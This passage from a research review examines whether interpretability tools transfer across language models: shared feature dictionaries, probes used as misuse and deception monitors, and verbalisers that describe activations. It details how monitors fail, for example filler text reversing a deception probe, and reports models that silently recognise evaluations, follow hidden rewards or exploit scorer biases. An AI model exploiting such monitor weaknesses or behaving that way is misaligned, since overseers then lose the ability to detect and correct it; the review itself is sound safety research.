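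The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When each model's encoder selected features independently, the median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 for two separate dictionaries of one model. All four encoders selected the same features for an average of 59 of the 128 places.

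Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first trained adapters that bring the activations of several models into one shared space, then trained an autoencoder on that space. Each input activates 32 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features. For any two models, the features active in both made up 59% to 61% of those active in either, which means that about 24 of each model's 32 active features were the same. Random sets of features would overlap by about 0.1%.

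### How joint training can produce a match

Such figures are hard to interpret because joint training can create correspondence in two ways.

Selecting the active features jointly for all the models produces a correlation by itself, because each feature is then on or off in all of them at the same time. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its strength when active varies independently in two models, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099 and each variance is 0.0125 − 0.0001 = 0.0124, so the correlation is 0.80 although the strengths are unrelated.

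Ognev and colleagues avoid this by selecting features separately with each model's encoder when they test the dictionary. In SPARC, an earlier method that always selects features jointly, the median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection and zero with separate selection. Ognev and colleagues' version of Universal Sparse Autoencoders for language models also had a median of zero. SPARC's zeros came mostly from rarely used features, and a core of frequently used features still matched across models.

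Joint training could also produce a match by selecting, from several dictionaries that would describe a model about equally well, one that suits all the models. This possibility is harder to exclude. The result shows that a common dictionary exists, but not that training on each model separately would have found it. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, removing the requirement to reconstruct other models' activations reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, so that requirement accounts for part of the match.

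Several other checks support a real correspondence. Shuffling each feature with others used equally often reduced the correlation to about zero. For all 12 ordered pairs of models, features from one model reconstructed the other's activations better than a direct linear map did. Ognev and colleagues also left out each model in turn, froze the dictionary trained on the other three, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the missing one. The correlation was again 0.79. This shows that the dictionary isn't limited to the models it was trained on, although the new encoder was still fitted to features learned from those models.

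On Wikipedia text the correlation was 0.72, which shows that the result isn't specific to the text used to train the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues take it as evidence that the sharing is a property of the models and not of their training text, but it doesn't show this, because the language models had probably all learned from Wikipedia.

Usama and Chang found that untrained language models can look more alike than trained ones, so an untrained model would be a useful control here too. Attaching one to the frozen dictionary would show how much of the 0.79 comes from the text alone.

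The evidence from Kim and colleagues is weaker on this point. Their adapters were trained to map the same text to nearly the same position in the shared space for every model, so almost any dictionary, perhaps even one with random directions, would activate similar features across models. OLMo, which they left out when training the autoencoder, overlapped with the others just as much, but its adapter had been trained to match the other models' average. They also screened nine models and rejected five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, because a linear map to Llama found the matching text less than 5% of the time. The result therefore applies to models already known to be compatible. Sadeghi and Becker found useful linear maps to a larger Gemma 3, however, so some of the rejections may reflect how the map was fitted.

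### Features with the same meaning but different effects

A shared feature usually responds to the same thing in each model. Ognev and colleagues compared four labels for each of 90 features, with each label based on a different model's strongest examples. For 88 of the features, all four labels named the same concept. But they had picked most of these features partly for their high correlations. In a broader sample of 100 features, only about 11% had automatic labels clear enough to use, roughly the same share as for separate autoencoders.

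Shared features agree less in their effects on model output. When the researchers added a feature's direction to each model's activations and compared the 30 tokens it promoted most, the median overlap between models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. This understates the agreement because the comparison counts translations as different tokens. For example, a geology feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Features that detected a single word or a month name never steered any model, however strongly the researchers added them.

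Wang and colleagues also found both similarities and differences in how Pythia and Mamba continue a repeated sequence. Both models store which token followed which and look it up later, but Mamba writes this information into its state one token late.

### Common features and rare ones

Features can also match closely because the concept is simple. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, features with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Features for broader themes mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can agree on a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, so a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that they represent different concepts. They also warn that autoencoders may miss rare features, which may differ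 more between models.

SharedSAE provides some evidence that rare features correspond less well across networks. The 3.4% of measured features with correlations near zero were typically active on 76 of 300,000 tokens, compared with 1,359 for features with correlations above 0.5. For some rare features, the same 15 examples produced the strongest activations in all four models, but Ognev and colleagues had selected these features because they matched perfectly, and the features responded to simple items such as "free", "United" and "bar".

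Too little data can also make a shared feature look specific to one model. Of 1,397 features that seemed specific on 20,000 tokens, 305 still did on 100,000. After further checks, Ognev and colleagues found 24 features that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. However, this search excluded the 19,190 features that no model used on more than 0.1% of tokens, which probably include any feature for something unusual.

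Evidence on safety-relevant features is even thinner. Ognev and colleagues used matched pairs of texts to search for 13 families of concepts from earlier interpretability research. They accepted a feature only if it responded in all four models and the new text that activated it most strongly matched the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they tracked a related topic instead. The six that passed include features for praise, hedging and hypothetical statements. The closest to a safety concept is a feature for negative emotion, which responds to both moral wrongdoing and distress, so using it to detect wrongdoing would also flag accounts of illness and war.

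This is unsurprising, since SharedSAE learned from 3.9 million positions in educational web pages. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would have come up about four times. A dictionary trained on dialogues in which models deceive or refuse would be more likely to contain the relevant features.

To test whether such a feature is really missing from another model, one could train ten autoencoders on each model with different seeds. If the feature reappeared in nine of the ten for its own model and in none for the other, the models themselves would probably differ. If it appeared in only two of the ten for its own model, its absence from the other model's autoencoders would be very weak evidence of a difference between the models.

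## Whether a monitor built for one model works on another

Developers already use probes to monitor deployed models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work led Google to deploy probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse. Probes add little computation because they use activations the model computes anyway. But to build one, developers have to collect and label the model's outputs, choose a layer and validate the result, then repeat all of this for the next model because its activations use different coordinates. If monitors worked across models, developers could avoid repeating this work, and an outside group could build a monitor on an open model for a company that can't share its own model or data.

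### A probe built on shared anchors

The translated probes in earlier sections needed a fitted map for each pair of models. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use relative representations instead, which describe an input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchors. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose 300 or 600 anchor prompts and run them through every model.
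2. For each input, join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so its list has 131,072 numbers.
3. Compute the angle between this list and the corresponding list for each anchor.
4. Train a linear probe on the angles from one model (the source), using labelled examples.
5. Freeze the probe and apply it to the angles from another model (the target).

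Every model gives one angle per anchor, however many layers or neurons it has. The target model only has to process the anchors, which need no labels. Joining the layers also avoids having to match layers between models, although layers with larger activations influence the angle more.

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of probe. The first read the model's state just before it answered a multiple-choice question and predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct option. The second predicted whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, would label the model's responses to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat unsafe. The third read the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the final answer would be right.

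Bakker and Louizos used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for the first two tasks. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so they used four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters for the third. Each model in turn was the target, and the others supplied the probes. To choose a probe without labels from the target, they tested each one on the remaining source models and picked the one with the best average.

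### Average results and individual failures

The table gives the AUROC for each task. TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ are the two-choice versions, and the probes predict the correct option. The last column gives the share of the anchored probe's above-chance performance that the selected probe from another model kept.

| Task | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Anchored probe, other model | Share kept |
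|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

On average, the selected probes kept 99% for the model's own choice, 91% for the correct option, 85% for unsafe outputs and 88% for mathematics. The mathematics result is particularly good because a probe from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target.

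The anchors are essential for transfer. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and neurons, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other without conversion. But on the question sets, ordinary probes averaged 0.48 when moved between the two models, while anchored probes averaged 0.94.

But some of the transfers included in these averages failed completely. On TruthfulQA, every probe moved to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model did well. Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. On BeaverTails, the probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.83 on Mistral, but the probe from Mistral scored 0.43 on Llama, so it ranked safe outputs above unsafe ones slightly more often than the reverse.

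Bakker and Louizos also tried models from families outside the original pools. Probes for the correct option still worked well, with averages of 0.90 to 0.94. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the mathematics probe from the other models scored 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787. A linear probe could therefore detect the information in GPT-OSS, but the probe from the other models did not. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may be partly because GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts.

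For unsafe outputs, the results on the new families ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. The lowest results came from BeaverTails, where the results are also the least certain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' outputs were unsafe, or about two to ten examples in a test set of 200.

### What the question probes may be detecting

Success at predicting the correct option is weaker evidence for monitoring than it looks, because a probe could score almost as well by reading only the model's choice. The six models chose the correct option 96% of the time on SciQ, 87% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA, so with two equally common options, such a probe would have an AUROC of about 0.96, 0.87 and 0.69. The transferred probes scored a little higher, at 0.99, 0.96 and 0.73, possibly because they also read how strongly the model favoured its choice.

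Two other results fit this explanation. Across the six models and all the question sets, other models' probes tended to work better on targets that were more accurate (rank correlation 0.976). A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on one with 70 billion. The larger model chooses the correct option more often, so the probe would do better on it even if it only detected which option the model chose.

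An overseer wants to know when the model's choice is wrong, and a probe of this kind would fail on those questions. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would show whether they have this problem. The mathematics probe doesn't have it, because it predicts whether the model's own solution is right, though some of its accuracy could come from recognising hard problems.

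### What a loss means when unsafe outputs are rare

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one. Overseers usually fix the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that the monitor flags, and measure what share of unsafe outputs it catches. At a 10% false-alarm rate, anchored probes trained on the target caught 82.0% of unsafe outputs on BeaverTails, while the selected probes from other models caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the target's own probes caught 65.9% and those from other models caught 53.0%.

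Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and 1% of them are unsafe, the same rate as OLMo-3-7B on BeaverTails. The table applies the BeaverTails averages to these outputs.

| | Probe trained on the target | Probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 820 | 635 |
| Unsafe outputs missed | 180 | 365 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 7.6% | 6.0% |

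The transferred probe kept 81% of the original probe's above-chance AUROC but missed twice as many unsafe outputs. Its average catch rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Both monitors raise far too many false alarms for people to review. The problem would be worse on ordinary traffic, because BeaverTails deliberately includes many prompts that elicit unsafe outputs. If only one output in 1,000 were unsafe, the transferred probe would catch about 64 and raise 9,990 false alarms. One remedy is to use the probe as a first filter and send what it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing probes with prompted language models gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

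The example assumes that the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 10% on the target. When unsafe outputs are rare, flagging the highest-scoring 10% of outputs comes close to this rate without requiring labels, but it doesn't show how many unsafe outputs are in the remaining 90%.

For this task, Llama Guard itself is a simpler portable monitor. It supplied the labels by reading text, so it can check any model's outputs directly. A probe that imitates it takes less compute to run but has few other advantages. Portable probes would be more valuable for properties that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether a model believes what it is saying.

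### Deception probes across model families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a deception probe transfers between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, which come from different families. The method resembles that of Bakker and Louizos, but uses 48 neutral anchor prompts and a single layer about two thirds of the way through each model. For each of 24 facts, every model gave an honest answer and a false one as part of a role-play. Probes trained on one model separated honest from false answers in another with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.98 across the six train-test pairs, averaging 0.933.

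The prompts for lies all followed the same role-play template, so Nyoma also used a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When both the model family and the kind of prompt changed, the average was 0.821.

The prompts for lies were also longer than those for honest answers, so a probe might detect length instead of deception. To control for this, Nyoma added meaningless filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer in the combinations with Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

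Adding a few meaningless words was enough to reverse a monitor that had looked nearly perfect. Nyoma leaves open whether the original Phi-3 result depended on length or whether the filler itself disturbed the model. The filler changed Phi-3's activations much more than those of the other two models, which supports the second explanation.

A more basic problem, even for Qwen and SmolLM2, is that Nyoma's prompts told the models to say something false, so the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. A useful control would keep the role-play or the game but ask for a true answer. A classifier given only the prompt would also help, since the prompt contains the instruction. An overseer is mainly concerned with models that lie without being told to, and this experiment doesn't include any such case.

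Deception probes can also fail on new datasets when the model stays the same. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied how probes for Llama-3.1-8B transfer to deception datasets they were not trained on. The directions that a probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training data. Restricting the probe to a few better-chosen directions made it perform nearly as well as one trained on the new dataset, so the useful signal was present but the original probe relied on something else. Moving such a probe to another model would preserve this error.

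### Probes moved to a model's successors

A probe should be easiest to reuse on direct successors of the model it was built for. Developers often turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat or reasoning model. The successor starts from the same weights, so its coordinates should stay roughly the same and the probe may work without anchors or a map.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a monitor built for one model works on another, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The monitors were linear probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both kinds contain alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?"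 is paired with "How can I kill a person?"

The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, their AUROCs changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The change was −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection of prompts, mostly from the OR-Bench benchmark. Yet the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

The angle was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked, partly because even a large angle may reduce the separation between the two groups of prompts only slightly. If the groups form round clouds of equal size and the direction between them rotates by 30 degrees, a fixed probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, and an AUROC of 0.93 falls only to about 0.90. The probes moved to the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angle. This could be because movement at right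 angles to a probe's weights doesn't affect its output.

A probe can keep its AUROC on a new model even when its old threshold no longer works well. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, but on the reasoning models they flagged 38% to 68%. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. One that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

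Tsatsos also trained a classifier on only the text of the prompts. It scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes on the base models scored 0.669 to 0.840, so the smallest advantage, for Llama-3.1-8B, was only 0.03. A probe that mostly responds to alarming words will transfer well, because every model represents the words in its input, but it offers little that a keyword filter doesn't. Reports of successful transfer should include a comparison with a text-only classifier.

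### Monitors after an update

Developers also modify a model while it is in use. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and applied 12 kinds of update to the models. Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and how often it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

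| Update | Fell by at least 0.05 | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

How well a probe held up depended as much on the property it detected as on the update to the model. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for separating the two kinds of XSTest prompt. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces personal information more easily because it is a narrow, detailed property that may lie along directions with little variation. The differences between properties also help explain why Duan's results differ from those of Tsatsos, who tested only harmful requests and trained on XSTest, the most stable of Duan's four tasks.

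Small drops in AUROC again accompanied larger losses in detection. For harmful requests, the median drop in AUROC over all the updates was 0.024, but with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Most of the information that the old probes missed after the update was still in the model. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, while maps fitted to shuffled pairs failed. A repair only had to regain half of the lost AUROC to count, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. A translation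 map can therefore keep a monitor working after an update if the developer still has the old version of the model.

Bakker and Louizos ran a similar test on two Qwen models, using XSTest. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most about 0.04. Combining the layers probably explains much of the benefit, because anchored probes on single layers of the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.07 to 0.13, more than the ordinary probes did.

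### Checking a monitor on its new model

Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict from unlabelled data whether a probe would transfer. They compared the distances between anchors in the two models, but the result had a correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC after transfer. CKA did not predict success reliably either. Target accuracy was a reliable predictor, at least on the question sets, but measuring it requires labels.

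So an average of 85% or even 99% doesn't show that a monitor will work for a particular model and property. Someone has to test it on labelled examples from the target model, which can take a lot of labelling. Estimating a catch rate of about 64% to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 90 unsafe outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding 90 at random means labelling about 9,000. Prompts written to elicit unsafe outputs reduce that number, but the monitor may behave differently on ordinary traffic. For deception, labels are hard to obtain because someone has to establish what the model believed.

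A portable monitor is still useful because it can be in place on the day a new model is released, before anyone has collected labels. It can also outperform an ordinary probe when the problems change. When Bakker and Louizos moved mathematics probes to both a new model and an easier set of problems, the AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.630 for ordinary probes tested on the same new problems but on their original model.

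A monitor may transfer between models without access to their activations. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a probe that uses a model's output probabilities to detect attempts to extract its hidden instructions. Without retraining, the probe transferred well between several models of the same family and kept substantial accuracy for many pairs from different families.

A transferred monitor also speeds up the labelled check. In the earlier example, 6% of the flagged outputs were unsafe, compared with 1% of all outputs, so someone labelling the flagged ones would find unsafe examples six times as fast as someone labelling outputs at random. Those examples could help train a better probe for the new model. The check also has to include outputs that the monitor did not flag, to find the unsafe ones it missed.

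## Whether a network's activations can be put into human language

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It could describe a property nobody had thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only the property its builder chose. Such a tool is becoming more valuable because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

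A verbaliser's fluency makes its mistakes hard to spot. Network A's activation for an indoor cat is two numbers, which give the animal and the setting. "A ginger cat asleep on a sofa" sounds like a better description than "an indoor cat", but the activation doesn't indicate the colour or the sofa.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the underlying problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the video may look normal even though the AI's internal state encodes that the diamond is gone. One could train a "reporter" to read the internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

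Training a reporter requires correct answers, and people can supply them only when they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters fit such data equally well. One translates the information in the AI's activations, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. They disagree only when the person would be fooled, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If the labels contain some human mistakes, the second reporter fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

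### How activation oracles work

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary English.
3. Near the start of the oracle's own computation, add each recorded activation to the oracle's activation at the matching placeholder.
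4. Let the oracle write its answer.

In step 3, if h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and v is the recorded one, the new activation is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

so the added part always has the same length as h. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, and about a million training examples teach it to interpret the additions. Some examples ask about instructions the target had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

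The most informative tests concern facts that don't appear in the text. One used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, so its weights did not contain the secrets.

That is good evidence that an oracle can read something from activations, but it was wrong 79% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess and don't express uncertainty. An overseer would therefore have trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones.

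### How natural language autoencoders work

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser V receives one activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

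‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely. The usual score is the share of variation explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

In the pet example, suppose the four kinds of photograph are equally common. The average activation is (0, 0), and its squared distance from each photograph's activation is 2. If V writes only "a cat" or "a dog", R's best guesses are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The squared error is then 1, and the score is 0.5. Adding the setting to the description raises the score to 1, so the objective rewards informative text.

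But the objective does not require the text to be true. "An indoor cat called Felix" also scores 1 if R ignores the name. V and R would score 1 even if V wrote "dog" for every cat and R turned "dog" back into the activation for a cat, much as a stitching connector can succeed with an arbitrary pairing of classes.

To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. Training on the summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the two models had not developed a private code.

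The explanations still contained many false statements about the input, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and trusting a detail more if it recurs in the explanations for several nearby positions in the text.

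### Whether verbalisers read more than the input

An overseer can already read the model's input, so a verbaliser is useful only if it adds information. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two earlier methods do so, using six kinds of factual question from previous studies, such as what a country's currency is. As a control, they gave the same language model the input text instead of the activations.

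| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbaliser, from one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, from the input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Reading the activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the recovered text, again with an average accuracy of 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore pass these benchmarks by reconstructing the input and answering from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

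To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the trained verbaliser gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With entirely made-up countries, foods and sports, it never answered correctly.

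The reverse test used a verbaliser that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, since the target had no information about them, but this one scored 12% to 45%, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain part of this, but the answers did not come from information in the target.

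Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and got somewhat better results. For the open-weight models, their oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. More varied training therefore seems to help a verbaliser recover the target's knowledge. But the open-weight targets answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles failed to recover most of their knowledge.

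Verbalisers worked much worse on activations from a different model family. On activations from one middle layer of Llama, a Llama verbaliser scored 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the kind of question. A Ministral verbaliser trained on Llama's activations scored at most 0.20. Since linear maps can carry concepts between language models fairly well, the problem may lie in how the verbaliser learned rather than in the activations.

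### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A description can be specific enough to single out an activation and still be wrong about it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested specificity and accuracy separately on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations. For each conversation, Denamganaï compared the verbaliser's explanation, treated as the true account, with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each text into an activation, and the test selected the text whose activation was closest in direction to the real one.

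The true account won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. The other alternatives were copies of the true account with one claim changed, such as "trademark" replaced by "copyright". The true account won only 60.2% of the time against these copies across 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

The reconstructor's errors help explain the difference. Its output was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. Changing one word to make a claim false moved the output by 1.6 degrees, but almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error grew by only 0.06 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction score therefore penalised harmless rewording more than a false claim.

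The experiment measures how badly the reconstructor checks details, not how often the verbaliser gets them wrong. It also relies on the original explanation being true. If the verbaliser had invented a claim that Denamganaï then altered, the original version was no more accurate than the altered one, which would push the result towards 50%. All the claims concerned the content of the conversation, so the results don't show whether a verbaliser can describe a model's plans.

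Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that gives more direct evidence that autoencoders with similarly good reconstruction can differ greatly in the accuracy of their explanations. They trained one autoencoder from sensible initial explanations and another from implausible ones. After training, the two explained nearly the same share of the variation (0.70 and 0.68), but a language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's.

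### Checking claims with a probe

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) altered 1,517 claims in explanations from a released Qwen autoencoder, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes were also about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts than the general topic, so many of the details may never have been in the activation.

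Dingeto then trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which every fact was known. All five standard runs developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use these codes, which exposed them. Released autoencoders may not have this problem. In Denamganaï's study, when an outside model reworded an explanation without changing its meaning, the median damage was 2.1% of the damage from substituting an explanation from another conversation.

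Dingeto addresses this by changing the target model instead of the verbaliser. During the target's training, simple linear predictors estimate chosen facts from its activations, and the training rewards the target for keeping those facts readable. Researchers can then check the verbaliser's claims with an independent probe. On Pythia-160M, such probes ranked the verbaliser's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training.

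This makes some claims checkable, but only those about content that someone chose in advance, so it loses much of a verbaliser's advantage over ordinary probes. The readability also fades within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, so the developer has to maintain it. The chosen content had little influence on the model, whose behaviour barely changed when Dingeto altered the activations that held that content.

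### The developers' best evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed their autoencoders at Anthropic, have evidence that the explanations are useful despite these errors. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. That language appeared in the explanations long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a foreign speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. False details do little harm when researchers use an explanation only to decide where to look and can check it independently.

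They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. They read explanations at 50 random positions in the model's responses in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in writing. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

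A verbaliser that merely summarised the input could produce much of this pattern, because benchmark questions are often recognisable from their text. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measure, but it would lower a summariser's count too. The steering experiment is more convincing because it left the prompts unchanged. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

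Another experiment tested whether an explanation described something that affected the model's behaviour. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at one position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while adding a random vector had a smaller effect. This is evidence of preserved meaning, because the edit never mentioned odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

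Their largest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these biases from fabricated documents. An AI agent equipped with the autoencoder could discover this cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, but an agent using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have stated what it had learned from the same documents instead of reading the activations. That would still help an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the translation was accurate. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an unaltered Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

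### Controls for a trustworthy verbaliser

These results suggest a set of controls that a verbaliser should pass before anyone relies on its descriptions.

| Control | What a trustworthy verbaliser should do |
|---|---|
| Give the same language model only the input text | Beat it on facts about the target that the text doesn't reveal |
| Use a target that knows different facts from the verbaliser | Give the target's answer, or none if the target has none |
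| Change the activation but keep the text the same | Change the description to match |
| Change one detail in a true description | Provide enough information to reject the altered version |
| Have a separately trained model read a paraphrase | Lose little information |
| Edit the description and add the resulting difference to the target | Predict how the target's behaviour will change |
| Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Be right more often when more confident |

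The third control is particularly useful because a monitor that read only the text could not pass it. Denamganaï proposes steering a model towards different personas while keeping the transcript fixed, then testing whether a monitor can identify the active persona. Researchers would know the right answer because they had chosen the persona, but they would have to confirm separately that the steering worked and that the steered activations were not too unusual for the verbaliser.

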